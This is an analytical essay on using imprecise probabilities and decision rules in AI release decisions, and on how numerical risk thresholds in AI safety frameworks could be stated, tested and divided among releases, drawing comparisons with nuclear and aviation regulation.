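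Ellsberg's problem shows that ranges can describe what many people do, but not that those people are right to do it. Some later experiments found this pattern of choices less often than the early ones did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people in the experiment are following a habit that serves them well elsewhere, since someone who offers you a bet on an urn may have chosen its contents. The same suspicion would be reasonable toward a developer that picks the tests for its own model, and it doesn't require imprecise probabilities.

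### Three decision rules for one release

A person with a single probability can choose the option with the best expected result. With a set of probabilities, the best option may depend on which probability is used. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for choosing in such cases. All three rule out an option if another has a better expected result under every probability in the set, and all three are equivalent to maximizing expected value when the set contains only one probability.

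In the earlier release example, the probability of disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the possible loss is $1 trillion. The developer can release the model as it is, add the $100 million safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk, or cancel at a cost of $5 billion. Suppose an $80 million safeguard that removes half the risk is also available.

| Option | Expected cost at 1 in 100,000 | Expected cost at 1 in 100 |
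|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Add the $80 million safeguard | $85 million | $5.08 billion |
| Add the $100 million safeguard | $101 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cancel | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The first rule, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its worst expected value. Here it selects the $100 million safeguard, whose expected cost is at most $1.1 billion.

No option's expected cost falls as the probability rises, so in this case the worst-case rule amounts to treating the probability as exactly 1 in 100, and the lower end of the range has no effect. If the upper end were above 4.9 percent, the rule would select canceling. A developer who thought the evidence too vague for one number may find it just as hard to say whether the upper end is 4 or 6 percent. More generally, critics object that evidence too thin for an exact probability is also too thin for two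 exact endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. That is reasonable for a theory of belief, but less reassuring when the exact upper end determines whether a developer cancels a $5 billion project.

Under the second rule, maximality, the developer rejects an option only if a single other option does better at every probability in the set. This rules out canceling, because the $100 million safeguard costs less even at a probability of 1 in 100. The other three options remain. They include releasing the model as it is, which looks terrible at the top of the range but best at the bottom, so no other option beats it at every probability.

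The third rule, Levi's E-admissibility, allows only options that are best on at least one probability in the set. An unprotected release has the lowest expected cost below a probability of 1 in 9,000, and the $100 million safeguard has the lowest above that. The $80 million safeguard is never best, because no probability is both above 1 in 6,250, where it beats an unprotected release, and below 1 in 20,000, where it beats the $100 million safeguard.

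Levi objected that maximality allows choices no committee member would make, such as the $80 million safeguard. A developer with ten similar releases would do better to put the $100 million safeguard on seven of them and nothing on the other three. That would cost an average of $70 million per release and remove 63 percent of the total risk, which is cheaper and safer than using the $80 million safeguard on all ten. Walley proved that the last two rules agree when such mixtures are available and the set includes its end points.

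The rules can disagree more sharply than this. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three options: a sure payment of 0.4 and two opposite bets that each pay 1 if they win. The first bet has between a 25 and 75 percent chance of winning. The worst-case rule requires the sure payment, E-admissibility forbids it, and maximality allows all three options. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with several others, including one that judges each option by its best case. In the AI example, that rule would favor releasing the model with no safeguard.

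Anyone who proposes to regulate AI with ranges therefore also has to name a decision rule. Under E-admissibility alone, the same evidence permits a developer either to buy the $100 million safeguard or to skip it. Levi allows further tests to choose between the remaining options, such as picking the one with the best worst case, which would select the safeguard. Without a further test, a wide enough range could permit almost anything the developer wanted to do.

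### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on ranges is acceptable, using two bets on some statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You are offered A and then immediately B, you know this in advance, and you learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

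Anyone with a single probability for H will accept at least one bet, because A is worth taking if H is less than 60 percent likely and B is worth taking if H is more than 40 percent likely. But suppose your range for H is 10 to 80 percent. Some probabilities in that range count against A and others count against B, so maximality and E-admissibility let you refuse A and then refuse B. If you refuse both, you get nothing, although accepting both would have earned you $5 whether or not H is true.

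A regulator could make a similar mistake in AI policy. Suppose two AI releases carry the same unknown risk, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The regulator requires a $1 billion safeguard for the first, and a month later waives an equally effective $100 million safeguard for the second. Each decision is the best one for some probability in the range. Together they waste $900 million, because requiring only the $100 million safeguard would have left the same total risk, whatever the true probability.

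Elga considers several ways to fix the problem. You could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of your range, but then the range would make no difference to what you do. Your range could narrow each time you act, but then putting on a raincoat would have to make you more confident of rain. Or you could follow a plan, so that refusing A commits you to accepting B. Elga replies that if you care only about money, B offers the same prospects whether or not you were offered A earlier, so having refused A can't change whether it is rational to refuse B.

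Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people who use ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that rules which merely permit refusing both bets are legitimate. The worst-case rule does better, because someone who uses it and looks ahead will see that accepting A leads to accepting B and getting a sure $5, while refusing A leads to refusing B and getting nothing. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not work against this rule.

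Elga's argument against plans also seems weaker for institutions than for individuals. A regulator has reasons to follow its own precedents that don't depend on the odds, because developers expect equal treatment and courts may require it. It can decide once how to treat all releases in a given range and then keep to that decision.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows Elga's title and endorses his conclusion. Its author therefore isn't concerned by the argument that nobody has an impartial, altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other, since that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

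### Learning that widens a range

Evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it, an effect known as dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes it on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. They toss the coin, and the statement lands face up.

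Before you looked, the probability of heads was 50 percent. Now the coin shows heads if and only if the statement is true. You had no idea whether the statement was true, so your range for heads becomes 0 to 100 percent. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

Safety tests can produce a milder version of this effect. The developer in the phishing example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would substantially help criminals, and its test detects such help 80 percent of the time. If the false alarm rate is unknown and could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, the probability is between 18 and 67 percent after a positive result and between 5 and 33 percent after a negative one. Either way, the developer's exact estimate becomes a range that still includes 20 percent.

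This is less strange if the range represents the views of a committee. The members agreed about the model but disagreed about the test, so once they have to rely on the test, they disagree about the model too. Real experts would do the same, and they would not seem irrational.

The consequences for decisions are harder to accept. Under the worst-case rule, free evidence can make a decision worse on average, which never happens with a single probability, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967. Suppose a bet on White's coin wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50. Afterwards its worst expected value is a loss of $10, so you would refuse it. Knowing this in advance, you would pay up to $2.50 not to look. A company that followed the rule might have a similar reason to avoid a test of unknown reliability, which is a bad incentive to build into a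 safety framework. A regulator could remove that incentive by making the test compulsory.

### Ranges that never narrow

The opposite problem is a range so wide that evidence can't change it. Suppose some evidence is 100 times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. A committee whose opinions run from 1 to 99 percent will move to between 50 and 99.99 percent. But if the opinions cover everything from 0 to 100 percent, which represents complete ignorance, they will still cover that whole range after any amount of evidence, because some members will have started close enough to zero to stay near it.

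This didn't trouble Walley, who thought such a belief too trivial to be useful and recommended starting from sets that express almost no opinion. Bradley (2022) likewise argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that the problem doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

A method Walley proposed in the 1990s treats each committee member as having already seen two imaginary tosses of the bent coin, split in any proportion between heads and tails. Before the first real toss, the range for heads is 0 to 100 percent. After ten heads in a row, the most skeptical member gives 10/12 and the least skeptical 12/12, so the range is 83 to 100 percent, with Laplace's answer of 92 percent in the middle. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the range is 49 to 51 percent. The width after n tosses is 2/(n + 2), so it shows how much evidence there is.

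For AI disasters, this method puts the probability of a disaster at the next release between 0 and 9 percent after 20 releases without one, and between 0 and about 1 in 1,500 after 3,000. With only the 20-release record, the worst-case rule would require cancelling the release in the earlier example. To get a narrower range, a developer has to bring in other evidence, such as capability tests and what is known about attackers, and how much that evidence narrows the range is again a matter of judgment.

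### Scoring a range

Nobody has found a satisfactory equivalent of the Brier score for ranges. If a forecast of "30 to 70 percent" is scored by whichever end is farther from the outcome, it gets 0.49 whatever happens, which is worse than the 0.25 that "50 percent" would get. If it is scored by its midpoint, it does exactly as well as "50 percent". If it is scored by the nearer end, it gets 0.09, but "0 to 100 percent" gets a perfect score every time.

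Other formulas won't solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no numerical score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper. A strictly proper score always makes honest reporting the one best strategy. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce can't consistently hold both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should sometimes be imprecise. They also offer a weaker condition that a score for ranges can meet.

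How much a developer loses by reporting ranges and giving up forecast scores depends on the question. A developer can collect many outcomes on whether outside testers break a safeguard within a month, so giving up scores there would mean losing the best known way to find out who forecasts well. Nobody can build a useful record of forecasting catastrophes, even with single numbers, so a developer who reports a range for one loses little.

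### A range and its midpoint

When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts, they treated a range as equivalent to its midpoint. They reasoned that the two have the same expected value if the probability is equally likely to be anywhere within the range. They accept that replacing a range with one number is wrong for uncertain quantities, such as the size of an army, but consider it correct for uncertain probabilities.

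For a single decision based on expected value, someone who knows how likely each probability in a range is can average them into one and doesn't need the range. If a release has either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the two are equally likely, the overall chance is about 1 in 200. But defenders of imprecise probability think the evidence may not establish that the two are equally likely. Without that information, there is no reason to prefer the midpoint, which in this case depends almost entirely on the upper end of the range.

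A midpoint that is correct for one decision can still be misleading for several. For example, 200 releases might all share the same unknown risk, with equal odds that it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one disaster is 87 percent at the higher risk and 0.2 percent at the lower, so the overall chance is 43 percent. A reader who saw only the midpoint and treated the releases as independent would calculate 63 percent.

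Reporting only the midpoint of a range also hides whether more research could change the decision. If the range includes the break-even probability, better evidence might be worth paying for, but to a reader who sees only "0.5 percent", the case for the safeguard looks settled.

### Why a tier is not a range

The edges of an imprecise probability depend on the evidence about a particular model and move when that evidence changes. A verbal tier such as "very low" also covers many values, but someone fixes its edges before looking at that evidence and doesn't move them afterwards.

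The following examples use tenfold tiers.

| What the evidence supports | Tier |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900 | Overlaps two tiers |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | Covers three tiers |

The first two assessors would report the same tier, although the first knows the risk about seven times more precisely. Only the first can be sure that the $100 million safeguard is worth buying, though the second comes close. The third has excellent evidence, but the estimate fits no single tier because it lies on a boundary. The fourth has to pick a tier and so claim more knowledge than the evidence provides. An undefined tier like Anthropic's "low" is even less like an imprecise probability, because it has no stated bounds.

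A range could have expressed Anthropic's position in August much better than the change from "very low" to "low" did. To use invented numbers, suppose the company's range had been 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its new doubts raised only the upper end, to 1 in 1,000. Each range takes only two numbers to state, but the change would have shown readers that the favorable arguments still stood and that the company was less sure of them.

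### Reporting probability and confidence separately

Authors can also give a probability and then grade the evidence behind it. The IPCC uses seven defined phrases for probability and five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts and studies agree. In its 2013 report, the panel judged that the warming eventually caused by doubling carbon dioxide was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius, with high confidence. It called more than 6 degrees "very unlikely", but with only medium confidence. Policymakers worried about extreme warming could therefore see that the judgment against it was less secure than the one about the likely range.

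The two scales help only if authors use both. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The key judgments contained none of the official probability phrases, so readers had to guess whether the agencies disagreed about how likely the claim was or how good the evidence was. Anthropic's "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" at least covers both likelihood and evidence, although it defines neither "low" nor "substantial".

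The IPCC's scales don't specify how decision makers should use a confidence level. Brian Hill, Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson, who work on decision theory and climate policy, propose matching it to the stakes. They start with several ranges nested inside each other, where the wider ranges are less informative but deserve more confidence. The more a decision maker has to lose, the more confidence they need in the range they use.

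Suppose a developer has medium confidence that a model's chance of causing a disaster is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, but high confidence only that it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The developer must decide whether to buy a safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk. For a small trial, the worst loss is $1 billion and the safeguard costs $100,000. For a full release, the worst loss is $1 trillion and the safeguard costs $100 million. The loss and the safeguard's cost are both a thousand times larger for the full release, so the safeguard breaks even at the same disaster probability in both cases, 1 in 9,000.

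A developer who decides by expected cost, using any single probability, would make the same choice for the trial and the full release. Hill's approach can lead to different choices. Medium confidence may be enough for the trial. The highest probability in the medium-confidence range is 1 in 10,000, and even at that probability the safeguard costs slightly more than it saves, so the worst-case rule allows the developer to skip it. For the full release, the developer must use the wider range, and at 1 in 100 the safeguard is clearly worth buying.

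Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin developed a precursor to this idea in 1982. As Elga describes it, they gave each probability function in a set a number for its reliability and applied the worst-case rule only to those that were reliable enough. Hill adds that the reliability required should depend on the stakes.

Many people think about dangerous technology this way, accepting a rough estimate for a reversible experiment but demanding much better evidence for something they can't undo. The approach also gives developers a good reason to do research, because better evidence narrows the high-confidence range, and if that lowers the upper end, a cheaper precaution may be enough. SaferAI's specialists already provide some of the information needed by stating how confident they are in their ranges.

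No theorem determines how much confidence each level of stakes requires, so somebody still has to decide. If the developer decides, it can call a full release a trial and so use the narrower range. The method also has the weaknesses of the worst-case rule, including its dependence on the upper end of the range. For the most serious harms, that end may be several percent or more, and applying the rule would then mean stopping unless the losses from doing so were extremely large. People will disagree about whether that is a mistake in the method or the correct response to knowing so little.

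## How thresholds in safety frameworks should be stated

A developer that compares the upper end of its estimate with a limit still has to choose the limit. Regulators of other dangerous industries usually state their limits as numbers. Most AI companies have not set a numerical limit, partly because they doubt anyone could check it.

### Numerical limits in other industries

To show that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide, rather than flying a prototype for a billion hours. If three independent systems do the same job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Regulators can inspect the design for anything that would make the systems fail together,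 such as a shared power supply. Airlines also fly so many hours that a badly wrong estimate would eventually show up in accident records.

US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to a reactor's core. Engineers calculate this risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators, and the historical record is a rough check on their results. At least five power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) have suffered such damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000. The reactors differed too much for this rate to show that any particular plant exceeds the benchmark, but it is a good reason to distrust very low calculated risks.

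The two British nuclear limits apply to the risk of death for a member of the public. An operator therefore has to estimate both how often the plant would fail and who would be exposed if it released radiation. The second estimate adds uncertainty, but an inspector can check each step.

Regulators disagree on how much risk is acceptable, even when their limits are precise. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear rules are especially strict about large accidents. They allow a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of 10 deaths but only a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 deaths, so a hundredfold increase in deaths requires a 10,000-fold decrease in probability.

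At the AI Action Summit in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed such limits with AI developers and officials. According to the OECD's account, participants warned that similar thresholds would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new, change constantly and have few past incidents to learn from. AI is also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything people might do with it. Others replied that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

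That reply partly answers the worry about missing records. But even early nuclear engineers could test a pump thousands of times and expect it to behave much the same way in a plant. AI developers have to estimate what criminals will do with a model, and criminals change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

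Suppose a company decides that a model may raise the yearly probability of a deadly biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000. It estimates that an AI able to solve half of a set of laboratory problems would add 1 in 50,000, and one able to solve 80 percent would add 1 in 5,000. The company might then require extra safeguards once a model solves 60 percent. It can then test each new model on the problems without estimating the risk again.

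Starting with risk lets a company use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it can avoid being much stricter about one than the other. Choosing the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder to call the risk acceptable regardless of the estimate. But Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

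Experts surveyed later that year mostly shared this caution. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
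| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

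The experts were much surer that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold than that it should be numerical. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement. But the two demands are hard to separate, because an outsider can't verify that a risk is "low" without knowing what "low" means.

Private-sector respondents were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents were in favor (0.70). The survey is somewhat limited as evidence because it did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea at all, and because Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

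The Frontier Model Forum took a similar position in February 2025, calling capability thresholds an effective compromise. The Forum represents companies that would have to obey any limit, but independent researchers share its doubts about current risk estimates.

### The EU Code and later proposals

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to state their acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they will treat a risk as acceptable. They must then compare each model with those criteria and decide whether to go ahead. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies set the criteria in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same point about the Code's risk tiers.

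But companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. One company could commit to stopping when a model can help novices make a known pathogen, and another could commit to stopping only when a model can design a new one. Both criteria might be measurable, but the second would allow far more risk. The Code makes it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitment than whether the commitment was strict enough.

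In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

A few developers have put numbers in their frameworks. Jackson and colleagues list several for cyberattacks. The company Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta refers to software flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. OpenAI proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later removed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks, which limits how often a model answers restricted questions.

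All these numbers measure what a model can do or how it behaves, and none sets a limit on the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues also criticize frameworks for using vague qualifiers such as "meaningful" and for treating every model below a cutoff as safe. They want thresholds to be quantitative, with the uncertainty shown, so that developers can see when they are approaching one.

Progress has been slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), another version of the review of twelve frameworks, scored every company below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

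The most detailed recent proposal is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which uses expected harm per year as a common unit for misuse so that outsiders can compare companies whose thresholds are worded differently. It estimates that giving the public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected losses from cyberattacks worldwide. Most of the inputs are the team's guesses, and the estimate assumes no benefit from defenders using AI. But the benchmark is $1 billion, so the model would exceed it even if the estimate were 60 times too high.

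The benchmark comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. Most of the estimated $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The estimate is therefore evidence that public access would be costly, but weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues used the same method and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. AI could make an attack much easier to plan, but the total risk might not change much if attackers still failed at the physical work. Few tests measure how much AI helps with the later stages, such as stabilizing and spreading an agent.

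### The parts of a threshold

"The risk is very low" leaves out almost everything a reader would need to check it. A complete threshold has seven parts, which a company might fill in like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and severity | A biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people |
| Marginal or absolute risk | The increase in probability compared with not releasing this model |
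| Period and unit | Attacks, anywhere in the world, that someone begins preparing within 12 months of the release |
| Probability limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Point of the uncertainty range | The 90th percentile of the estimate |
| Who estimates | A panel from outside the company, with a regulator's approval |
| Action | No release until new safeguards bring the estimate below the limit |

With this threshold, the company could replace "the risk is very low" with: "The panel's median estimate is that the release would raise the probability of such an attack by 1 in 33,000. Its 90th percentile estimate is 1 in 2,500, which is above our limit of 1 in 10,000, so we will not release the model yet." Without it, the company could easily have described the same evidence as "very low" risk and released the model.

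The description of the outcome should define what counts as causing a death, as well as how many deaths. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone could include very remote effects, so they also consider counting only direct harms, such as those caused by criminals who use the model. The choice changes which harms the limit covers, even if the number stays the same.

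A threshold for marginal risk needs to specify a baseline. Stating only the relative increase isn't enough, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Even an absolute increase leaves open whether the world "without the model" includes similar models from other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two baselines a company can use to measure the risk its model adds: what was available at a fixed date, such as 2023, or what is available when it releases the model. The fixed baseline makes comparisons consistent but puts careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals ignore it. The moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies each add 1 in 20,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, each stays under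 a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they add about 1 in 2,000. A regulator could prevent this by also setting an absolute limit for the whole industry.

The period a threshold covers has to suit the harm. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months fits a company's yearly planning, but that a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. Counting an attack in the period when preparation begins, as in the example, avoids leaving out attacks that take longer to prepare, although it makes the estimate harder.

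The unit can also make a risk look much smaller than it is. One in a billion per flight-hour is a very demanding limit, but the same limit per conversation would allow a chatbot that had a billion conversations a day to cause about one serious harm every day.

The last part, the action, ties the estimate to a decision. Meta's 2025 framework assigns one action to each of its three tiers: release the model, don't release it, or stop development. A company that promises only to "consider" safeguards above a limit could do nothing and still keep its promise.

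### Which point of the range to compare

In the example, the model passes on the median of 1 in 33,000, which is less than a third of the limit, but fails on the 90th percentile of 1 in 2,500, which is four times the limit. Two honest companies with the same estimate could therefore make opposite decisions unless their frameworks specify which figure to use.

The average matters too, because expected harm depends on it. Suppose the panel's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, a common shape for estimates that could be wrong by large factors. The average probability is then about 1 in 4,300, nearly eight times the median, because it depends mostly on the high end of the range. The model therefore also fails when judged by the average.

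Under the same assumption, the panel gives a 28 percent chance that the risk is above the limit. A company that used the median would release the model anyway.

The median is therefore a poor choice for catastrophes. The average is the natural choice for a company that weighs costs against benefits, and an upper percentile suits irreversible harms. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend a larger safety margin for more serious and irreversible harms. Using an upper percentile also gives the company a reason to do more research, because it could release the model if better evidence lowered the 90th percentile to 1 in 12,000, even if the median stayed at 1 in 33,000.

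A regulator should add the safety margin openly and only once. Suppose it thinks society would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 to be safe. If it then also requires companies to use the 90th percentile, it has added a second margin, about thirteenfold in this example. It may want both margins, but unless it records the reason for each, a later regulator could remove one by mistake or add a third.

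The panel's 90th percentile is a judgment, and people often give ranges that are too narrow, so the true risk may be above it more than 10 percent of the time. A regulator can test the panel's ranges on questions whose answers will be known soon.

### Dividing a yearly limit among releases

Because risks add up over releases, a regulator that wants to limit the total has to divide it. If the industry may create at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given disaster each year, and companies plan 20 equally risky releases, each can have

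(1/1,000) / 20 = 1 in 20,000.

This keeps the total within the limit even if the releases aren't independent, because the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If one shared flaw caused all the risk, the rule could be up to 20 times stricter than necessary.

The total allowed risk also has to be divided among models that companies released earlier. If companies release 20 models every year and each stays in use for two years with the same yearly risk, 40 are in use at any time, and each can have a risk of at most 1 in 40,000 a year.

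Dividing a total risk limit into equal shares is simple but not always sensible. American rocket-launch regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old rules would have blocked a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from the other hazards, but allowed one with 30 in a million from each, which has a higher total risk. The new limit allows both. AI companies could likewise give a larger share to an especially useful model, as long as they reduced the shares of their other models.

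### What testing can show

Some of the numbers in a risk estimate can come from tests. Suppose a safeguard has a fixed chance p of failing in each trial, and testers see no failures in n independent trials. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound, which is approximately

3/n.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

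| Trials with no failures | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

(For 10 trials the shortcut gives 30 percent, so the table shows the exact figure.)

A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. Even a safeguard ten times better than required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a much better safeguard or more trials.

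The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Thirty thousand versions of the same trick are closer to one independent trial than to 30,000. Ordinary users' questions are a poor substitute for attacks by people who look for weak points and share what they find.

Nor is the failure rate of a safeguard the probability of a disaster. Suppose ten groups a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a group that gets help has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack. If each group tries once, the yearly probability of an attack is about

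10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

If each group tries 1,000 times, it has a 63 percent chance of getting through, and the yearly probability rises to about 6 percent. Blocking accounts after a few suspicious attempts could therefore reduce the risk far more than halving the failure rate would.

Small tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues discuss a test in which a model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent for several models that never succeeded, but ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent.

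Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with their method, the lower bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success would still trigger the rule. That may well be a sensible precaution, since one success proves that the model can do the task. To require more than one success, they would need a higher threshold, such as 1 percent, which one success in ten attempts would not reach but two would.

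They also want testers to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance. Models succeed more often when they can work for longer, so a company could otherwise keep a model below the threshold by giving it too little time. They propose a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. At that budget, 30,000 attempts would need 3 trillion tokens, so very small failure rates are much easier to demonstrate for short conversations than for long attacks.

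### Objections to numerical limits

A company that loses money whenever a risk estimate exceeds the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. It can do so without lying, because if it multiplies five uncertain factors and makes each a third lower, the result falls by a factor of more than seven.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators do their own checks on the estimates, or require companies to use more outside assessors and have each one estimate a separate stage of the problem. An assessor who estimates only how often attackers would obtain a pathogen can't easily tell what figure would put the total below the limit. A regulator could also compare many assessments. If most estimates fell just under 1 in 10,000 and hardly any just over it, that would be strong evidence of steering.

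Companies can interpret undefined words to suit themselves even more easily than they can adjust numbers, and numbers make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues note that companies without an explicit tolerance still define acceptable risk through the safeguards they choose, but outsiders can't easily examine the level of risk this implies. They would easily notice if a company changed a stated tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

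Companies may also treat a limit as permission to cause harm up to it. A company that estimates its risk at 1 in 20,000, below the limit, might see no reason to spend more on safety. But if the possible loss is $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 million, and a $10 million safeguard that removes 90 percent of it is worth buying.

British regulation requires risks between the two limits to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported a similar rule for AI (0.90). Critics say the rule is vague and can lead to excessive caution. A regulator could make it more precise by setting a ratio of cost to benefit, for example by requiring any safeguard that costs less than three times the harm it is expected to prevent.

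The hardest objection is that acceptable risk is a political choice. Nobody can calculate from test results how many expected deaths a medical discovery is worth, and most of the people who would bear the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. Participants at the AI Action Summit warned that stating a threshold as a probability can hide how much it depends on values, because the number looks like a technical result.

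According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have chosen limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. All three methods require value judgments. For example, maritime regulators used aviation figures to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it might leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery and doesn't subtract the harm to people the technology makes worse off.

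This is a good argument against letting companies choose the limits alone, which the experts in the survey strongly opposed (−1.43). They also mildly opposed letting governments choose alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Some developers also want governments to have more power. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks.

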